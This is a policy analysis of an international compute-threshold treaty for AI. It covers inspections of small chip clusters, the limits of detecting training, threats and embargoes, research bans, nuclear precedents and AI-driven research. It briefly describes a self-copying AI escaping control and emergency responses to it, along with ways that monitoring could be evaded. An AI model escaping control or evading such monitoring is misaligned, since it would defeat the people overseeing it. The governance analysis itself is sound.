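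By the same test, states could probably control a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, because it costs billions of dollars, only a few companies can supply the chips, and the owner can't hide the building. Sixteen H100s are much harder to control, since they fit in two servers that a dealer can deliver and an ordinary technician can install. Gaming cards are harder still, because they are inexpensive, widely sold and easy to hide.

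In the 1990s, the performance needed to design a weapon stayed fairly stable while the level that states could not control rose towards it. With AI, the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as the uncontrollable level rises. Suppose such a model needs 10^26 FLOP today and states cannot control clusters smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents. If cheaper chips raise that cluster size 1.39-fold a year, the two levels meet after 2.4 years at r = 3 and 1.3 years at r = 10. If states can control everything above 16 H100-equivalents, the two levels meet after 5.3 and 2.9 years respectively.

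Raising the limit was also less risky then. A country that bought a faster computer still needed plutonium, engineers and preferably test data to build a bomb, whereas a dangerous AI model might need only a computer to run on. And American computer makers lobbied hard for higher limits because they were losing sales. So the precedent is better evidence of what governments do when a limit reaches ordinary products than of what they should do about AI.

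### Inspecting smaller and smaller clusters

The most direct response is to keep lowering the size at which inspections start. Scher and colleagues would work down to their limit of 16 H100-equivalents in stages:

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Most useful ways to find it | Threshold arrives (r = 3) | Threshold arrives (r = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, inspections | 13 months | 6 months |
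| 1,000 | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews with technicians | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 | Day 100 | Inspections, interviews, sting operations | 5.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 16 | Year 2 | Owners' reports, payments for chips, sting operations | 6.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 | Never | None | 9.5 years | 4.5 years |

At r = 10, states that adopted a 10^26 threshold would have to start registering small clusters within 16 months to finish before the threshold fell to 16 chips. Universities would probably be among the easiest small owners to find, since Scher and colleagues expect governments to be able to get academic purchase records easily. People who bought smuggled chips would be among the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for roughly 6,000 to 60,000 clusters of 16. Sixteen H100s use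 about 11 kilowatts, which wouldn't stand out on the electricity bill of most office buildings.

The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and the United States and China must both agree to each. That might be enough to check a few suspicious data centres, but not thousands of server rooms. Other states would have to trust that country's own police and tax officials to check almost everything else.

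#### The cost to science

Inspections would affect research well before the ban did, because the draft requires approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Princeton's 300 H100s would perform that many operations in about 23 hours at 40% of peak speed, and Denmark's Gefion would take less than five hours. A Danish research group would need permission from both the United States and China to train a model for five hours on all of Gefion. It would also have to show officials its data, which might include medical records.

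Scher and colleagues would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger monitored facilities and let the owners use them remotely. They don't consider this too onerous, because many people already rent computing power remotely. Barnett similarly suggests restricting small buyers' purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent. Remote use would suit a laboratory that needs a lot of computation once a year much better than a hospital that had to keep patient data on site by law.

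Small states would have to host the inspectors and enforce the rules without a vote on the thresholds. Scher and colleagues propose that the members of the Executive Council pay for the technical body, so the United States and China would cover its budget at first. But Denmark would still need permission from those two governments to use a computer its taxpayers had helped to buy.

#### Automatic monitoring

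Better technology could make inspections less intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes chips that would count their own operations, but estimates that developing them would take 18 months to four years and getting them into wide use another four years. The total is five and a half to eight years, by which time the threshold would have reached every university in the table, even at r = 3.

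Existing methods of detecting AI training make too many mistakes. Power use alone can't distinguish it from climate simulation or molecular modelling, which many university supercomputers run. Classifiers that also use network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the owner wasn't trying to fool them. If a university runs 1,000 jobs a month, a 5% error rate means 50 wrong results to investigate.

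Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of 16 would already be hard to find, and chose that limit partly because lower ones seemed less and less feasible. They accept that the technical body might have to cut it to eight, but halving the limit would delay the problem by less than eight months at r = 3, and less than four at r = 10. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and consider it "certainly not morally desirable" to try. Inspection can therefore only postpone the problem unless something else stops the decline in required compute.

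### Threatening a university or a neutral state

A foreign government can't threaten a university without also threatening the country it is in. A Chinese warning to Princeton would be a warning to the United States, and an attack on Gefion would be an attack on a member of NATO. Singapore has no such protection, but it trades heavily with both the United States and China, and either would suffer serious political and economic damage if it bombed a data centre there.

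Force becomes even harder to justify as the number of suspects grows. Suppose ten clusters are large enough to cross the threshold, and one of them is running a dangerous project. If intelligence services always recognise that one and wrongly suspect 5% of the others, a suspected cluster has about a 69% chance of being the dangerous one. If the threshold falls until 1,000 clusters could cross it, with still only one dangerous project and the same error rate, that chance drops to about 2%. No responsible government would attack on such evidence, and its rivals would know this.

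Scher and colleagues reply that if superintelligence could kill everyone, it makes no difference where it is built, and their draft allows force as a last resort even against states that never joined or have since withdrawn. Barnett adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also enforce the rules on others. This is believable if a whistleblower has exposed a project clearly trying to build superintelligence, but much less so if the only evidence is that a university owns 300 chips.

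Economic pressure is a more credible threat. Under the draft, the parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement, and could also stop them from renting chips abroad. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a small state that refused to join would soon fall behind. But an embargo works slowly, and in four years at r = 3, the compute needed to train a dangerous model would fall 81-fold, so the state's remaining old chips might be enough. The embargo would also hurt every hospital and weather service in the country that used the same chips.

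### Stopping the decline at a floor

States could instead decide in advance that the threshold will never fall below a certain level. A floor of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be just above what Gefion can do in 90 days, so of the clusters in the table only MareNostrum 5 could exceed it in that time. A threshold that started at 10^26 would reach this floor after 2.7 years at r = 3 and 1.3 years at r = 10.

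A floor would do little harm to science. Universities could plan years ahead, and small states could keep their national systems without asking permission. Threats would also remain more credible, because they would apply to fewer and larger facilities. For deterrence alone, the best floor might be a facility size that intelligence services can reliably find.

The problem with stopping the threshold at a floor is that dangerous models will keep needing less compute to train. If r = 10 and the threshold had exactly matched the compute needed to train a dangerous model until it reached the floor, such a model would need only 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year later. Princeton's cluster could then train one legally in seven weeks. About two years after the threshold stopped, 16 H100s could train one in 90 days. At r = 3, it would take a little over four years to reach that point.

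A floor would still slow AI development. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, which combined with efficiency gains at r = 3 has been equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute each year. With a fixed limit, only the threefold gain from efficiency would remain. On a logarithmic scale that is 44% of the previous pace, assuming the limit doesn't change r. States that only wanted more time to prepare might accept this, but it would not be enough for states that thought the first dangerous model would be fatal.

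One compromise would be for states to threaten each other only over AI training above the floor, and leave anything smaller to national law. The Danish government can regulate Gefion far more easily than the United States or China can, and without threatening anyone. This works only if governments roughly agree on the danger. A state that thought a neighbour's laws were too weak would turn to sanctions or force again.

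### Testing models instead of counting operations

Another option is to let anyone train a model and intervene only if tests show that it is dangerous. Universities could then use as much compute as they liked on harmless research, such as modelling proteins or the weather. The rule wouldn't need to change as training became more efficient, because it would be based on a model's dangerous abilities rather than the compute used to train it.

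Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities too, but nobody can test a model until it has been trained. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk.

Testing doesn't penalise small states for owning chips, which may make it seem fairer to them, but somebody has to write the tests and decide what counts as passing. If the United States and China do that, other states would still be obeying rules they had no part in making, and would also have to show their models to foreign officials. A small university might also find it harder to pay for safety tests on every model than to stay below a limit on compute. Testers could exempt very small training runs to keep the cost down, but they would then need a compute threshold again, and a way to decide when to lower it.

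Threats of force work particularly badly with this approach. By the time a test shows that a model in Singapore is dangerous, its developer may have copied it to several portable drives, so destroying the data centre might not reduce the danger. A rival would have to threaten force over the model's release or use, and would have great difficulty checking either. Tests would be more useful for supervising large developers and showing when the compute threshold is wrong than for replacing the threshold.

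### Relying on defence

If none of this works, governments could stop trying to prevent dangerous models and prepare for them instead. Before such models became widespread, they would fix software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile vaccines and protective equipment. They would not have to threaten universities, and science would face few new restrictions apart from those on dangerous biological work.

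Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough. It is weakest against biological weapons and loss of control. Even for software, there would probably be a period when AI could attack systems that nobody had yet secured.

If states gave up prevention, the burden of defence would fall hardest on small states. The United States can pay for its own defences, and its companies would have the best models to help build them. A small state that had never trained a dangerous model would face the same attacks with fewer experts and less money, and might have to wait for larger countries to share vaccines or software fixes. It would no longer face inspections, but it would have had little say in either setting the threshold or giving up prevention.

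Late intervention could also be far more destructive than early prevention. Barnett cites a RAND report on how governments might respond to a dangerous AI system that had escaped and was copying itself between computers. The options include trying to shut down the global internet and setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses. The pulses could also disable hospitals and power stations on the ground, most of which presumably have no shielding.

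## Could states stop the decline by restricting research?

A compute threshold has to keep falling only because researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less compute. If states could stop this research, the threshold could stay where it is, and inspectors would never have to search university server rooms. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limits on research as well as on training. They concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but think their agreement would fail without it.

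The argument assumes that training becomes three times as efficient each year (r = 3). The minimum size of cluster that inspectors watch would then have to fall by two-thirds each year for them to stay equally sure that nobody is training a dangerous model. Starting from the detection floor of 10,000 H100-equivalents, they would have to watch clusters of 16 within six years and gaming computers within ten.

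Scher and colleagues also worry about alternatives to deep learning (the method behind today's models), such as copying the wiring of a brain. These would probably need far less compute, so a threshold chosen for deep learning might not cover them. People learn from much less data than current models do, so better algorithms very likely exist.

### What a slower decline would buy

Restrictions probably wouldn't stop progress completely, but slowing it would still help. If r were 1.5 instead of 3, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take 2.7 times as long to fall to what a cluster can do in 90 days:

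| Cluster | r = 3 | r = 2 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 500 (illustrative university) | 3.8 years | 6.0 years | 10.3 years |
| 16 (largest unmonitored cluster in MIRI's draft) | 6.9 years | 11 years | 18.8 years |
| One RTX 5090 graphics card | 10.9 years | 17 years | 29 years |

For the 16-chip cluster, that is almost 12 extra years. But the gain depends heavily on the starting value of r. Halving r from 10 to 5 would add only about 17 months. If the higher estimates of r are right, restrictions would have to prevent most progress to add much time.

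If r stays at 3 for two years before the restrictions take effect, the threshold reaches 16 chips after about 15 years instead of 19. A single discovery could shorten that time even more. Another one as large as the transformer, with its 7.2-fold saving, would equal nearly five years of progress at r = 1.5.

If chip prices fall and the university in the table keeps replacing its chips on a constant budget, the threshold reaches it after 5.7 years at r = 1.5, instead of 10.3. This is one reason to restrict research on chips as well as on algorithms.

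### What researchers could no longer do

Article VIII of MIRI's draft covers four kinds of research:

1. Training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper in compute.
2. Ways to train a model across scattered sites, or to evade the thresholds.
3. Better ways to manufacture AI chips.
4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The treaty's technical body would classify this work as "controlled" or "banned". Researchers could continue controlled work if their government monitored it and let the body review it. Banned work would have to stop, and no government could fund, host, teach or publish it. The prohibition is this broad because a company in one country could hire someone in another to operate chips in a third, and the drafters want all three governments to be responsible. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling,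 would remain legal.

American and Chinese inspectors would check the code for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP against the technical body's list of approved techniques. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research. Either government could veto an addition to the list, so a technique that made models safer might stay off it for political reasons.

The list would apply only above 10^22 FLOP, and many important discoveries took far less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/250 of the limit. Sixteen H100s at 40% of peak speed could repeat them in under two hours. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main calculations, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 27 hours on the same chips.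 The researchers presumably also ran experiments they didn't publish, but the limit leaves a lot of room for those. The list could stop developers from using a new method in a monitored run, but they could still invent one in experiments below the limit.

### Keeping track of a few thousand people

Governments would therefore have to monitor researchers as well as computers. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research. The published contributor lists for six leading models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, add up to 2,708 names. Allowing for companies that don't publish lists, Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

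These figures are from 2025. If staff numbers grow 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates for leading companies, a staff of 5,000 people would grow to about 29,000 in two years. The wider pool includes about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences and millions who know the basics.

American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present. They would also track where these people worked, and place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from restricted research. The number of interviewers needed is manageable. If each did 400 interviews a year, 50 could see 5,000 researchers every three months, and 700 could see everyone who attends the conferences. It would be harder to find interviewers who know enough to notice a lie and aren't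 themselves on the list of people to watch.

The draft relies on whistleblowers to expose what interviews miss. Governments would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum, and secrecy clauses in whistleblowers' contracts would be void. Whistleblowing is probably the most promising part of the scheme, since people inside a secret project may fear superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues also mention paying whistleblowers, but warn that this might look like bribing citizens to betray their country. Intelligence agencies would contribute what they learned on their own.

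### Would a compute cap slow research by itself?

States might need fewer restrictions on research if limits on compute already slowed it. Researchers test new methods by training models, so with less compute they can test fewer ideas, or can test them only on small models.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments are the main constraint. They study the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The research organisation METR measures it. In their model, it depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, and algorithms improve as companies run more experiments. After a while this gives:

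ln r = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute grows half as fast, ln r halves too, so an r of 3 falls to 1.7. If it stops growing, r gradually falls towards 1.

They estimate r by working out how much of the past growth in time horizons can be explained by more training compute, and attributing the rest to algorithms. The result is about 3.5, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. Unlike the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, it includes improvements made after pre-training.

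One test of the model compared differently sized versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, time horizons rose with training compute at a fairly steady rate on a logarithmic scale. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't test whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, the question that matters for a treaty. The model also assumes the time horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so either compute has been growing much faster or something else has sped up progress.

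The basic model leaves out researchers entirely, and therefore rules out any acceleration from AI doing research. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version with staff in it. Using rough estimates for OpenAI, it becomes:

ln r = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth rate of experimental compute + 0.67 × growth rate of staff)

If experimental compute stopped growing while staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, r would eventually settle at about 1.35. The threshold would then take about 25 years to reach 16 chips.

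#### Can researchers do without big experiments?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from the same data on whether staff can make up for missing compute. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between research compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if one input can readily replace the other and 0 if more of one is useless without more of the other. One estimate was 2.58, which implies that staff could replace a lot of compute.

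But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the best current models. Those models have grown so fast that experiments of that size have become more expensive even as compute got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of about zero, meaning extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

The researchers don't say which model is right. They have only 27 observations, and they assume research compute is always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

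Even if the second model is right, a cap on individual training runs might not slow research. The cap makes the largest permitted model smaller, so experiments at that scale need less compute. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for 1,200 runs at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Without restrictions on research, the cap could speed up the search for better methods at that scale, where progress would undermine the cap. To slow research reliably, states would also have to limit total experimental compute.

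#### Small experiments and large gains

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) separate methods that help at any scale from methods that help mainly in large models. In their experiments with small language models, the first kind together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The second kind made the smaller models worse, but this disadvantage disappeared as the models grew. They conclude that limits on hardware may slow progress but can't stop it.

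A cap could also cause researchers to miss discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments at MIT FutureTech to attribute most past gains to methods that save more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method can look unimpressive in a small test. Researchers might then abandon it without learning what it could do. They think that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

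Barnett, by contrast, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. He catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and about half would still have been possible if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation to test, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics.

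His catalogue leaves out failed experiments, closed models and much of the later testing at scale, so it probably understates how much compute the field needed. The compute needed is also rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the typical innovation that needed substantial computation would take about 10^24 FLOP, and a cap might then be more effective. But researchers with little compute might look for methods that take little compute to discover and are most useful for small models, which are the methods a state with a compute threshold would least want them to find.

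The evidence is fairly consistent if a cap mostly prevents people from using the best methods at scale and does less to stop them from inventing new ones. A negotiator could reasonably expect r to fall somewhat, but shouldn't count on an r of 1.5 without restrictions on research.

### Where a research ban could fail

The most immediate problem is telling dangerous research from useful research. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer with results on translation from English into French and German, so under the draft it might have passed as research on a particular application. Safety research is hard to classify too, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

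Scher and colleagues propose that officials answer researchers' questions about doubtful cases and give people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. This might work for companies with lawyers. A student who found a faster training method would have less reason to report it, since officials would keep it secret.

States also can't recall methods that are already public. The draft doesn't require them to, because it aims to stop further progress, but a method leaked after the treaty begins couldn't be recalled either and could help every secret project in the world. Companies already keep some of their best methods to themselves, and a method known to a few companies is easier to contain than a published one. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that this secrecy could considerably slow progress for smaller developers, though they would still catch up in the long run if any shared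 progress continued.

Secret government programmes are harder to rule out. As Barnett points out in *The Closing Window*, a state that won't let inspectors into its military data centres probably won't let them see its classified research either. Even a state with no secret programme has to convince its rivals that it doesn't have one. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to cooperate.

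Barnett replies that few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited several of the best. Governments could also pay researchers to do something else. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up a centre to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Doing the same for AI researchers would cost far more. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. The restrictions they propose would still cut such a group off from most of the help researchers now get from each other's publications.

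The ban would also threaten scientific freedom. It would cover teaching and publishing ideas that consist largely of mathematics and code, and a government could use the register of researchers to harass people it disliked. Scher and colleagues answer that a company or government with sole control of a superintelligence would be a much greater threat to freedom, but that argument is persuasive only to people who already think superintelligence may be close. A voluntary agreement would be less coercive. Biologists agreed at Asilomar in 1975 to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA, but unlike AI developers, they weren't competing for a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

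### What nuclear secrecy achieved

The United States has restricted a whole field of knowledge before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all data on making nuclear weapons and their materials are secret unless officials release them. The rule can apply even to ideas that private citizens come up with on their own, so lawyers call such information "born secret". The National Nuclear Security Administration now sets the exact boundaries, and MIRI's draft would give its technical body a similar job.

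Secrecy didn't preserve the American monopoly for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, helped by design information that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from inside the wartime project before the Act existed. Britain had been a wartime partner but lost access to American data under the Act, and it tested its own bomb in 1952. In the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. In under three years they had a design that experts thought would work.

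The law was also hard to enforce against publishers. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the born-secret rule violates freedom of speech.

Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Secrecy probably helped limit the number, because other countries had to spend time and money repeating research. Control over plutonium and enriched uranium very likely helped more, since the physicists at Livermore had a design but no fissile material to build it with.

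A compute treaty would restrict AI chips as nuclear controls restrict plutonium, but it would have to rely much more on secrecy. Cochran and Paine estimate that advanced skills reduce the plutonium needed for a small bomb only about threefold. At r = 3, AI researchers reduce the compute needed for a given capability by that factor every year. The American government also began with most nuclear knowledge inside its own project, whereas AI methods are spread across companies, universities and public code. Congress had to loosen the Act in 1954 so that companies could build a civilian nuclear industry, which suggests that a ban covering AI would face strong commercial pressure.

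Encryption may be a closer comparison, because it is also mathematics that people turn into software. The United States controlled it as a military technology until 1996, but strong encryption programs had spread around the world by then.

### When AI systems do the research

Interviews, asylum and criminal penalties all depend on people doing the research. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective if AI systems can do it instead. In the version of the Whitfill model that includes staff, if AI made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year, r would be about 4.3 even with no growth in experimental compute.

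Scher and colleagues want states to act before such systems exist. In August 2025 they thought running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so their draft allows it under light supervision. That assumption already looks weaker, given how much of its research Anthropic says Claude now leads. A treaty signed now would probably have to restrict what companies use existing models for, which would be much harder for inspectors to check than whether somebody is training a new one.

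The need for human researchers and experiments might still slow AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several possible bottlenecks, including a shortage of human labour if AI can help with only some parts of research. If experiments are essential, as in the second of Whitfill and Wu's models, a limit on total experimental compute would slow AI systems doing research as well as human researchers. If their first model is right, more AI labour could make up for having fewer experiments, and the limit would have much less effect.

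Research restrictions would be especially hard to enforce on small clusters. The 16 H100s that anyone could keep unmonitored have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the largest open-weight models. A group could therefore run one of these models as a research assistant without inspectors knowing.
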